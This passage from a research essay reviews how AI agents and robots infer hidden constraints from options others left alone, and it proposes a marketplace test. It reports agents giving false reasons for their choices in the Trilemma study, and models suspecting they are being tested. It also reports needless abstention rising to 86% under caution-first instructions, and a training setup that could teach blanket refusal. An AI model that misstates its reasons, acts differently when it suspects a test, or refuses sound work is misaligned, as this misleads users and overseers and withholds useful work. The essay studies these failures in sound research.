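So neglect is strong evidence only when the option was attractive to the people who neglected it. The figures also assume that every walker knew all three routes. Scobee and Sastry's formula has no term for whether a demonstrator knew about a route, so it treats someone who never noticed the best route the same as someone who refused it. Wang Rong similarly assumed that the travellers on his road had noticed the fruit and refused it.

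Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on simulated demonstrators that crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and were rewarded more for shorter paths. From 100 demonstrations, it correctly inferred several hidden constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Demonstrators heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence was little evidence of a ban. When the method had fewer than ten demonstrations and a loose standard of proof, many of the constraints it inferred were false.

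In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and used walks across the empty floor to learn which paths people normally prefer. The method detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and added three false constraints. A looser standard might have found the missing squares, but it could also have added more false constraints.

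The method can learn a constraint only if every demonstrator obeys it. A single trespasser on a closed route would stop the learner from inferring that the route is closed, no matter how many walkers had avoided it. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax this requirement because records of real behaviour often include violations.

### Why learners forbid too much

Forbidding a route that no demonstrator used never makes the demonstrations less likely under the model, and usually makes them more likely. A learner that can choose any constraint will therefore forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do. To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry add one simple constraint at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit too little, as measured by the KL divergence between the demonstrators' behavior and the model's predictions.

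This safeguard can fail on the hill. Suppose all ten walkers took the middle route. The divergence is 1.41 with every route open, 0.31 after the learner marks the best route as closed, and 0 after it also marks the worst as closed. Scobee and Sastry preferred to stop when a constraint would reduce the divergence by 0.1 or less, so their method would mark both as closed. It would do the same if a single walker took the middle route, because the divergence depends on the proportion of walkers on each route, not their number. By Bayes' rule, one walker should raise the chance that the best route is closed only from 10% to 25%.

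Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, reduce this problem by using demonstrators with different tasks. A friend making toast in your kitchen and a friend washing the dishes will both avoid breaking the plates. But the one making toast may never go near the sink, so a learner that watched only that task might conclude that the sink was forbidden. Watching the other friend wash the dishes would correct this mistake. If a harmless place has a 20% chance of being on the way in any one task, the chance that it stays unvisited falls from 80% after one task to about 11% after ten.

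Their learner alternates between finding the most rewarding behaviour for each task under its current constraint and changing the constraint to penalise that behaviour as much as possible relative to the demonstrators' behaviour. It uses the same constraint for every task.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten tasks that differed in starting point or goal. The robot could walk through the walls, but the demonstrators avoided doing so. When the learner used only one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining them didn't work either. But when the learner fitted a single constraint to all ten tasks at once, it approximately recovered the walls.

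Kim and colleagues show that recovering the constraint exactly may require a different demonstrator for every combination of state and action, and the constraint must have reduced each one's reward. For a grid of 81 squares with eight possible moves, that is 648 demonstrators. They settle for a weaker guarantee: after enough tasks, the learner should on average be about as safe as the demonstrators on new tasks of the same kind. Despite this limit, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the method to learn which states are unsafe.

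An agent that finds an uncontested option often doesn't know what its predecessors wanted. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this harder case. Its example is drivers with different destinations and driving styles who obey the same safety limits. If the limits apply to averages, such as the average risk of a crash, then any mixture of safe driving styles is also safe. A car that drives like one person half the time and like someone else the rest of the time stays within any such limit that both people obey.

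Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, nothing outside these mixtures is certain to be safe. Any other behaviour is dangerous under some combination of aims and limits for which every demonstrator did as well as possible. An option that no demonstrator took is outside every mixture, so a learner that needs a guarantee of safety must avoid it, even if the demonstrators had no use for it.

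Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted this way can do little more than repeat what others have done, and may perform very badly on a new task. The restriction loosens as the demonstrators become more varied. Even then, the learner could never be the first to take an uncontested option.

### What the demonstrators could have done instead

One 2026 method treats any behaviour that looks unfamiliar as suspect, while another searches for untried behaviour that would have earned the demonstrators more reward.

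*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes SafeQIL, which learns without identifying the constraint. SafeQIL estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and a second program scores how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, SafeQIL receives a penalty instead of the task's usual reward. It also lowers its estimate for an action if that estimate exceeds the one for a comparable action in the demonstrations.

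SafeQIL was tested on four simulated robot tasks, with 40 human demonstrations of each. Costs measure how much a robot violated safety constraints hidden from the learner.

| Task | Reward: no safety training | Reward: SafeQIL | Reward: people | Cost: no safety training | Cost: SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 | 49 | 34 |
| Circle | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 | 392 | 29 |
| Button | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 | 299 | 70 |
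| Push | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 | 245 | 57 |

The people broke no safety rules on any task. SafeQIL cut violations by 30% to 92%, but on three tasks it earned less reward than the people and still broke rules they had kept. It therefore made both kinds of mistake, avoiding safe behaviour that would have earned more and failing to recognise some dangers. Results on the Button task also varied greatly between training runs.

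Older methods had similar trouble. One that infers an explicit constraint reduced cost on the Button task to 35, but its reward fell to −14. On the Goal task, its cost was higher than that of a robot with no safety training.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) infer constraints from the rewards that demonstrators passed up. Their learner uses the demonstrations to model how the robot moves, then makes small random changes to a demonstrator's actions and simulates the results. If a changed version would have earned more reward, including expected later reward, the learner treats it as evidence of a constraint. Versions that would have earned less are not evidence, just as the agent learned little from the ten walkers' neglect of the worst route.

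The reasoning is a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a demonstrator did as well as anyone could without breaking the rules, and a simulated alternative does better. If the alternative broke no rules, the demonstrator could have followed it and earned more, which contradicts the first assumption. So the alternative must break a rule somewhere. The proof doesn't show where, so the learner marks the whole simulated path as more suspect.

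In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the regions their learner thought unsafe with the truly unsafe ones. They divided the area of overlap by the total area covered by either, so a perfect match would score 1. Their method scored 0.707 on average, compared with 0.425 and 0.379 for two rivals. On five robot tasks, it committed 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than the stronger rival. On one of these, it committed 2.8 violations per thousand steps, compared with the rival's 87.5, but earned a reward of 1,130, compared with 1,257. The new method learned only from safe demonstrations, while the rivals also learned from 200,000 steps of additional behaviour, some of it possibly unsafe.

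But the proof fails if the demonstrator overlooked a better course of action. The learner can't distinguish a shortcut that an expert never noticed from one that a rule forbids, so it will mark both as unsafe. Even an expert who is only slightly off the best course can mislead the learner. In a simpler test, the learner knew that a wall existed and had to find its position from one demonstration. The wall was at −3. The learner put it at −2.98 for one robot and at −2.05 for another, whose demonstrations were further from the mathematical conditions for optimal behaviour.

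*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) suggests a way to allow for imperfect demonstrators. People in a driving simulator steered around a box and between some trees. The method treated a route as certainly unsafe only if it would have been at least 10% better, by the task's objective, than the one the person took. It treated smaller advantages as weaker evidence of danger. An agent could treat uncontested options the same way, since experts may overlook a slightly better option but seldom miss a much better one in plain view.

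### What people have left undisturbed

Sometimes an agent has no record of what its predecessors did and can see only the world they left behind. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) try to learn from the state of that world. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break a vase in the way. But Alice has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. She would probably have broken it by now if she didn't care about it.

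For each of many possible sets of preferences, the robot simulates what Alice might have done and calculates how likely she was to leave the room as it is. It then adopts the preferences that make the present state most likely and weighs them against its instructions. Inverse reward design, by contrast, treats the instructions as the evidence.

In simulations, the robot walked around the vase. It also learned that some changes were welcome. When it saw two apples in a basket, it inferred that Alice wanted apples picked and picked more. In another room, one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was running, so the robot used the second battery to keep the train going. A simpler robot that tried to minimise change did worse. When the train was breakable, that robot stepped on it at once, because a broken train stays in the same place.

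The method failed when Alice had never had a reason to go near the vase. The robot knew where she had started and that her shortest path didn't pass the vase, so it learned nothing from the vase being intact and broke it. Suppose a careless person has a 10% chance each day of breaking a vase in the middle of a room, but only a 0.1% chance of breaking one in a far corner. After 30 days, the middle vase has a 4% chance of being intact and the corner vase a 97% chance. If a careful person never breaks either, an intact middle vase is about 24 times as likely with a careful owner as with a careless one, but an intact corner vase is almost no evidence of care.

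The robot did avoid the distant vase when Shah and colleagues didn't tell it where Alice had started. It had to consider every possible starting point, and from some of them her shortest path would have passed the vase. So it reached the right answer by assuming that Alice might have had more exposure to the vase than she did.

The longer Alice has lived with an intact vase, the more likely it is that she wants it intact. But if she has picked only two apples in all that time, she probably doesn't care much about apples. In the simulations, a robot that overestimated how long she had been there still learned what to avoid, but it became worse at working out what she wanted done.

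### Five explanations for the same record

Even when demonstrators choose perfectly and know every option, their choices may have several explanations. Chou and colleagues tested a 5-by-5 grid containing a U-shaped unsafe region. Each square could be safe or unsafe, so there were 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible unsafe regions. They counted how many were still consistent with the demonstrations, first using only the squares that the demonstrators had crossed and then also using the more efficient paths they had passed up.

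| Demonstrations | Possible regions, from paths taken | Possible regions, also counting cheaper paths not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The paths not taken were very informative, but any further demonstrations would fit all three remaining candidates for the unsafe region. This is because two squares were still in doubt, and no path that improved on the demonstrated ones went through just one of them. Chou and colleagues also prove that a learner can be certain only about the part of an unsafe region within one step of its edge. Any path that goes deeper must first cross that part, so the demonstrators' avoidance of the path reveals nothing more about the inside. An agent may therefore learn where others stop without learning what is beyond that point.

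A bigger gap is that the evidence doesn't show why the constraint exists. In Scobee and Sastry's example, the speed limit and the weak engine produce the same record, although one is a law and the other a lack of ability. The table applies five explanations to the hill's best route.

| Why the walkers avoid the route | Should the agent avoid it? | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Danger: a bridge may collapse | Yes, unless it can cross safely | Accident reports or an inspection |
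| Taste: the view is ugly | Only if it shares their taste | The same walkers avoid other ugly routes |
| Inability: the path is too steep | Not if it can climb the path | Stronger walkers use it |
| Law: the land is private | Yes, unless it has permission | People with permission use it |
| Harm to others: birds nest on the path | Yes | Walkers return after the nesting season |

Seeing more walkers avoid the route can't settle which explanation is right. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the route is dangerous, a 15% chance that something else would keep every walker away, and a 75% chance that nothing is wrong with it. After ten walkers have avoided the route, the agent can practically rule out the last possibility, and the chance of danger rises to 40%, where it stays even after a thousand walkers have done the same.

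An agent that would lose five times what it stands to gain should stay away until it knows more, because a 40% chance of danger is well above its 17% threshold. If other reasons had started out six times as likely as danger, the chance of danger would level off at 14%, and the agent could take the route if those reasons didn't apply to it. It can decide without distinguishing all five explanations, as long as it knows whether the reason binds it, as a law or harm to others would, or is one it can disregard, such as somebody else's taste.

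Taste is the hardest explanation to rule out, because these methods usually assume that the learner already knows what the demonstrators wanted. Suppose the walkers dislike the view so much that the best route is worth 0 to them instead of 3. There would then be a 39% chance that ten walkers would all avoid it even if it were open and safe. Their avoidance would favour a closed route over an open, safe one by only 2.6 to 1, instead of 57,000 to 1.

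Scobee and Sastry could attribute the volunteers' detour to the obstacle because they had already observed how people crossed the empty floor. An agent with old records can make the same comparison to narrow down why people avoid an option. If people used a route every day until last month, a lasting dislike of the view can't explain why they stopped, but a new danger or a new law could.

It also matters whether the walkers face a ban or a penalty. A perfect reward-seeker who takes a route worth 2 and leaves one worth 3 could be obeying a ban or avoiding a penalty greater than 1. Suppose a prize worth 10 is then placed at the end of the avoided route. The agent should collect it if the penalty is 2, but not if the route is banned. Chou and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by assuming that they know the demonstrators' costs. Lindner and colleagues show that a learner can't always avoid it by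 treating the constraint as a penalty, since there may be no single penalty that explains the behaviour of demonstrators with different aims.

### When the agent is unlike the demonstrators

An agent may correctly infer that others avoided a danger and still be wrong about its own risk. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car in a forest. A driver who wants to avoid hitting a tree must also avoid every combination of position and speed from which the car can no longer stop or turn in time. Safe drivers never enter these states, so a learner will mark all of them as forbidden, not only the place where the tree stands.

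The size of this forbidden region depends on the car's brakes. At 20 metres per second, a car that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop, while one with half the braking power needs 50. If the learner has watched only cars with weak brakes, it will forbid travelling at that speed within 50 metres of a tree. A car with strong brakes that follows this rule will stay 25 metres farther from the tree than it needs to at that speed.

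The opposite mismatch can be more dangerous. If the demonstrators had strong brakes, the record will show cars travelling safely at 20 metres per second only 30 metres from a tree. A car with weak brakes that copied them would crash. It can still learn where the tree is from the record, but it has to plan ahead using a correct model of its own brakes.

Qadri and colleagues confirmed part of this with two simulated vehicles driving around a round obstacle. One could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. From roughly 200 demonstrations of each, the learner inferred a larger forbidden region for the less agile vehicle. They suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different abilities and keeping only the region that all of them avoid, which should match the obstacle more closely. By the same logic, an agent should give more weight to avoidance when predecessors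 with very different abilities have all avoided an option, since a shared weakness is then a less likely explanation.

An agent can't use that test when it can do something nobody could do before. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it to stay there, but their actions aren't why it is still there, so a robot using the researchers' method would not infer that people want it. The researchers think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable AI systems. Likewise, if no predecessor could have taken an option, the fact that none did is no evidence about whether they would have minded.

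## How the inference could be trained and tested

The methods for inferring constraints start from recordings of demonstrators whom a researcher has chosen as good examples. An agent working among strangers has no guarantee that they are good examples, so it would have to use its own successes and failures to learn when other agents' behaviour is worth using.

### What agents have learned by watching others

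*Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which an agent learned the reverse of Wang Rong's lesson, to avoid the places another agent visited. The other agent, the demonstrator, had been trained to walk into lava on a small grid. The learning agent saw where the demonstrator went but not which actions it chose. It received a reward for reaching a goal, plus a bonus that grew with the KL divergence between the places it visited and the places the demonstrator visited. On six grids, the better of two versions reached 85% success with 4% to 69% less training than an agent without the bonus.

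The bonus makes untouched squares attractive, which works only because the researchers knew the demonstrator was a bad example. If the demonstrator had been careful, those squares could have been the dangerous ones, and the agent could not tell which kind of demonstrator it was watching.

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) let agents learn for themselves whether others were worth following. Three identical tiles lay on a grid, and an agent had to keep visiting them in a hidden order. It earned 1 point each for the first tile it reached and every correct tile after that, and lost 1.5 points for each wrong one. Experts moved around the same grid, but the agent got no extra reward for copying them.

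Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because it strengthens the actions that lead to reward, so a learner that has earned no reward learns nothing from watching an expert succeed. These learners collected the single point for the first tile and stopped. Ndousse and colleagues then gave the learner a second task, predicting the next image it would see, which it could do well only by keeping track of the experts. Most learners trained this way outscored the experts. They waited while an expert took the penalties for finding the order, and then followed the same order.

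When the researchers removed the penalty, the agents explored alone and did not come to rely on the experts. A learner that guesses between the two remaining tiles loses 0.25 points on average with the penalty, but would gain 0.5 without it.

One learner also came to rely so heavily on experts that, after about 500,000 episodes, it had stopped exploring whenever none was present. The tiles were as rewarding as before, and the experts left them alone only because they were absent. The learner recovered when the researchers changed its training so that it was alone in 75% of episodes, and it could still follow experts when they were present.

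*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) was inspired by young animals that learn fear from a parent. The agent had to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ended the episode without any penalty, so the agent's reward never showed that the road was bad. The researchers gave the agent 38 short image sequences of someone approaching the road and 38 of someone moving elsewhere. A memory network compared the agent's last few views with these examples and subtracted reward when their similarity to the dangerous ones passed a threshold.

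With a low or medium threshold, episodes lasted 129 to 135 steps on average, compared with 115 for an agent without the fear signal. But none of these agents reached the goal more than occasionally. An older version that learned from single images lasted only 61 steps. It received some penalty almost everywhere, so its best option was to end the episode quickly by walking into the road.

Unlike these agents, which learned only whom to follow or what to fear, people also infer what others want. *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a student in a food court who sees people linger at one stall and move on quickly from another. In the paper's experiment, 682 people steered avatars in search of a hidden, moving reward zone and could see one another's movements but not one another's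 rewards. Larger groups scored better. The improvement was more than simple copying could explain, but about what the researchers expected if players took another player's stop as a sign of reward.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, model the decision whether to watch at all. A player wants a treasure chest behind a barrier, and only one of several wizards has the amulet that opens it. Another character may know which wizard that is, but may be after a different chest. Watching costs 1 point a step, walking costs 3, and approaching a wizard costs 5. The model considers each thing the other character might want and believe, and calculates:

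average cost of watching = Σ chance of each explanation × (cost of watching until it is settled + cost of finishing alone)

Suppose searching alone would cost 30 points. If the other character needs the same amulet, watching for six steps reveals the right wizard and finishing costs 18 more points, for a total of 24. If it doesn't, the player realises this after three steps and still has to search, for a total of 33. The player should watch only if the chance that the other character needs the amulet is more than one in three.

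By the same reasoning, an expert who walks past a nearby wizard has probably shown that the wizard doesn't have the amulet, but only if the expert needs the amulet.

Ying and colleagues set the model's parameters in advance and compared it with the choices of 298 people. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Versions that left out either the reasoning about goals or the weighing of costs scored 0.21 or less. But the players knew who was an expert, and the characters never copied one another, so the game doesn't show whether people can also infer exposure and independence.

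### Language models and offers that are too good to be true

An offer that is too good to be true raises the same question as a full plum tree. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, then had agents based on six language models carry out ordinary requests on them. The share of cases in which agents went through with the scam ranged from 11% with GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Agents went through with fraudulent investments 34% of the time, and one confirmed a plan that promised a return of 8,000% in 450 days.

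Agents had already mentioned a specific risk in 45% of the cases where they fell for a scam. When Wu and colleagues asked the models outright whether a site was a scam, they recognised 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain most of the failures, although the question itself may have made the models suspicious. Adding a one-sentence warning to the request cut the scam success rate by 24 percentage points in three models, and the completion rate for tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points.

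Agents rarely looked for other people's experience. Only 13 of the 492 deceived agents opened a page of reviews, terms, contact details or company information after the main warning sign appeared. In 100 further runs, two of the models had permission to consult other websites, and neither did.

Haste can have the same effect. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI assistants bought meals and building work from AI sellers. The assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. A buyer that takes the first proposal can't learn much from whether others have turned it down. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), language models played sellers who offered a free item to anyone who would pay for delivery. Buyers paid in 61% of 1,200 conversations, but a guarded buyer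 who wanted to check the seller's identity paid in only 21%.

When a page shows what other buyers think, agents use that information. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of 17 models. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues randomly changed the prices, ratings, review counts and positions of eight products on a page, and found that three models favoured products with more reviews. When a seller in Bansal and colleagues' market falsely claimed to have 50,000 satisfied customers, two small models paid it more often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

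A product with few reviews may be bad, or it may just be new. Wu, Bansal, Allouah and their colleagues did not tell their agents how many buyers had seen an offer and passed it up, so their results can't show whether agents would distinguish these cases. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) rules out the inference by instructing agents to treat an option as unsafe only if a written note names it, and never to guess at danger.

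Agents could instead ask one another why they stayed away, but the answers may mislead. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had language models assign work for employees of a simulated company. Private messages showed that two employees refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because he had harassed them. Of 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 107 gave a false or misleading reason, such as a better fit with another task. A newcomer who saw them avoid Bob's project would have been right to suspect a problem, but most of the agents' explanations would have hidden the reason.

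### A proposed test

None of these experiments separates the reasons an option might be left alone. The following proposed test could do so, but it has no results yet.

An agent buys surplus parts for a workshop through a trading site that five other buyers also use. Every offer has the same price, discount and style of description. One lot in ten has a hidden defect. A sound lot saves the workshop $1,000, and a defective one costs it $5,000. The agent reads the site's records, states the probability that a lot is defective, and then buys it or leaves it. The tester varies four things independently.

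| Factor | First setting | Second setting | What the agent can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The lot is sound | The lot has a hidden defect | Nothing |
| Exposure | Each buyer has a 50% chance of noticing the offer | Each has a 5% chance | How many offers each buyer usually opens |
| Independence | Buyers decide alone | The last four copy the first | Whether the site shows buyers earlier decisions |
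| Aims | Buyers need the same parts | Buyers mostly need other parts | What they usually order |

Simulated buyers with some knowledge of the defect have to decide whether to buy each lot. If the tester wrote "none of the five bought it" beside every lot, sound and defective lots would have the same record, and the right answer would be 10% every time. As in the opening example, a buyer who notices a lot could take it with probability 0.8 if it is sound and 0.1 if it is defective. For buyers who mostly need other parts, the 0.8 would drop to 0.2.

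When all five leave the lot, Bayes' rule gives these chances of a defect:

| Buyers | They decided alone | Four copied the first |
|---|---|---|
| Often looked, same aims | 52.5% | 15.0% |
| Seldom looked, same aims | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| Often looked, different aims | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Seldom looked, different aims | 10.2% | 10.0% |

At these stakes, the agent should buy the lot unless the chance of a defect is above 17%, which happens in one of the eight cells. An agent that bought everything would therefore choose correctly in the other seven. The tester should report each cell separately and run the top-left one more often than the rest.

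If that cell contains 10,000 lots, 1,000 are defective and 9,000 are sound. All five buyers leave about 774 of the defective lots and about 700 of the sound ones. An agent that buys all 1,474 untouched lots gains $700,000 on the sound ones and loses $3.87 million on the defective ones, so it should leave them all.

Now suppose the buyers seldom look and nothing else changes. They leave about 975 defective lots and 7,338 sound ones untouched. Buying all of these would earn about $2.46 million, which an agent that always avoids untouched lots would give up.

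Scoring has to allow for unavoidable mistakes. Even a perfect reasoner leaves 700 sound lots in the first case, so only false alarms beyond those count against the agent. In the second case, a perfect reasoner buys 975 defective lots. Those losses are bad luck rather than missed hazards, because the abstentions were barely evidence of a defect. The tester should also show the agent some lots with no record of other buyers. If it refuses those too, its caution doesn't depend on what other buyers did. *AgentAbstain* (2026) offers a precedent for scoring both kinds of error, since its paired tasks measure whether an agent acts when it should and holds back when it should.

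An agent can have a low average error and still be poorly calibrated. If it answered 17% in every cell, it would be wrong by only about 9 percentage points on average, but by more than 35 in the cell where the answer matters most. A better measure is how far its answer moves when one factor changes. When the buyers are independent and share the agent's aims, its answer should rise from 12% to 52% as exposure increases.

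The tester should score an agent's stated probabilities separately from its purchases, since Wu and colleagues' agents often named a risk and paid anyway. Asking about danger may itself make an agent more cautious, so the tester should leave the question out of half the runs. Some runs could also give the agent all the probabilities. An agent that succeeds in those runs but fails with the ordinary records can do the arithmetic but can't judge exposure, copying or aims from the records.

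The wording of the records may also affect the results. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) found that language models' responses varied with group size when a report gave a percentage, but not detectably when it gave a count. So "none of five" and "0% of five" may get different answers. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a small test in which DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in all seven cases after an explicit warning and in none after a factual description of the same risk. The records in the proposed test should therefore state facts and avoid words such as "danger", and the tester should try both counts and percentages.

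### How training could go wrong

A developer might train an agent on famous disasters in which someone took an option that everyone else had left alone and regretted it. Every untouched option in the training data would then be dangerous, so the agent would earn full reward by avoiding them all, without learning to check who had examined them. It would pass a test made of similar disasters and then refuse thousands of sound lots from the seldom-visited site.

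Instructions can produce a similar blanket rule without training. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* reports that telling Gemini 3 Flash to put caution first raised its rate of needless abstention from 10% to 86% across 51 cases.

Training on ordinary experience has the opposite problem if hazards are rare. Suppose 1% of lots are defective. Even in the cell where abstention is most informative, five abstentions raise the chance of a defect only to 9%, so the agent should still buy. An agent that ignores other buyers therefore loses nothing in training. If it then moves to a market where 10% of lots are defective, it will make the mistake that cost $3.17 million in the example. At these stakes, five abstentions should never change the agent's decision unless at least about 2% of lots are defective.

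Adding more defective lots to the training data is a risky remedy. If half of the training lots are defective, the agent should refuse every lot that comes without a record, and it may keep doing so in a safer market. It would be better to vary the proportion of defective lots between batches and show it to the agent, so that the agent has to combine the proportion with the record.

The agent also needs feedback on its false alarms, or its early caution can become permanent. In a simulation, the developer can reveal each lot's true condition after the agent decides. Outside a simulation, the developer would have to pay for inspections or for occasional purchases that the agent would not have made. Ndousse and colleagues' results suggest including many lots with no other buyers, so that the agent can still judge lots on its own.

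### New hazards and familiar experiments

An agent trained on cracked parts may learn to recognise the descriptions that go with cracks and ignore the other buyers' behaviour. The tester should therefore keep some kinds of hazard, such as stolen goods, a safety recall or a hidden contract term, out of training. If the agent has never met a hazard and the description gives no hint of it, the agent can detect it only from the other buyers' behaviour. To check for hints, the tester can remove the records of that behaviour. If the agent still avoids defective lots more often than sound ones, the descriptions contain hints.

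This check matters because an agent can be right for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues' agents stopped and warned the user in 1,700 cases, but in 817 of those they did so before the decisive evidence was on the screen. Some of those agents may have noticed real signs of fraud, but the researchers acknowledge that certain fake signs of trust appeared only on the scam sites.

Some evidence suggests that learning from others can carry over to new situations. Ndousse and colleagues moved their agents, without further training, to a grid with four tiles and to a maze, each with new experts. The agents followed them and did far better than agents trained alone or trained to imitate. But following an expert to a goal is easier than working out why several strangers ignored an option. A test of the second skill should include kinds of buyer and hazards that were absent from training.

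Language models may also recognise that they are in an experiment. The PIMMUR auditors found that recent models could often identify what a study was testing, and Taraz and colleagues often saw models write that they might be being tested. A model that suspects a scam test has good reason to refuse, since 87% of the sites in *ScamWorld* were scams. When Wu and colleagues told three models that their payments were real and irreversible, the share of successful scams fell by only 1 percentage point. The models may already have believed the payments were real, or may not have believed the message.

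A tester can make recognition less likely by using new stories, without banknotes, urns or plum trees, and by placing the offers among many routine purchases. The eight cells also help, because a model that recognises the story and applies its familiar moral will avoid the untouched lot every time and be wrong in seven of them.

A good test result may not hold for later versions of a model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from products in the bottom row of the page to products in the top row. A developer would need to repeat its test with every new release.
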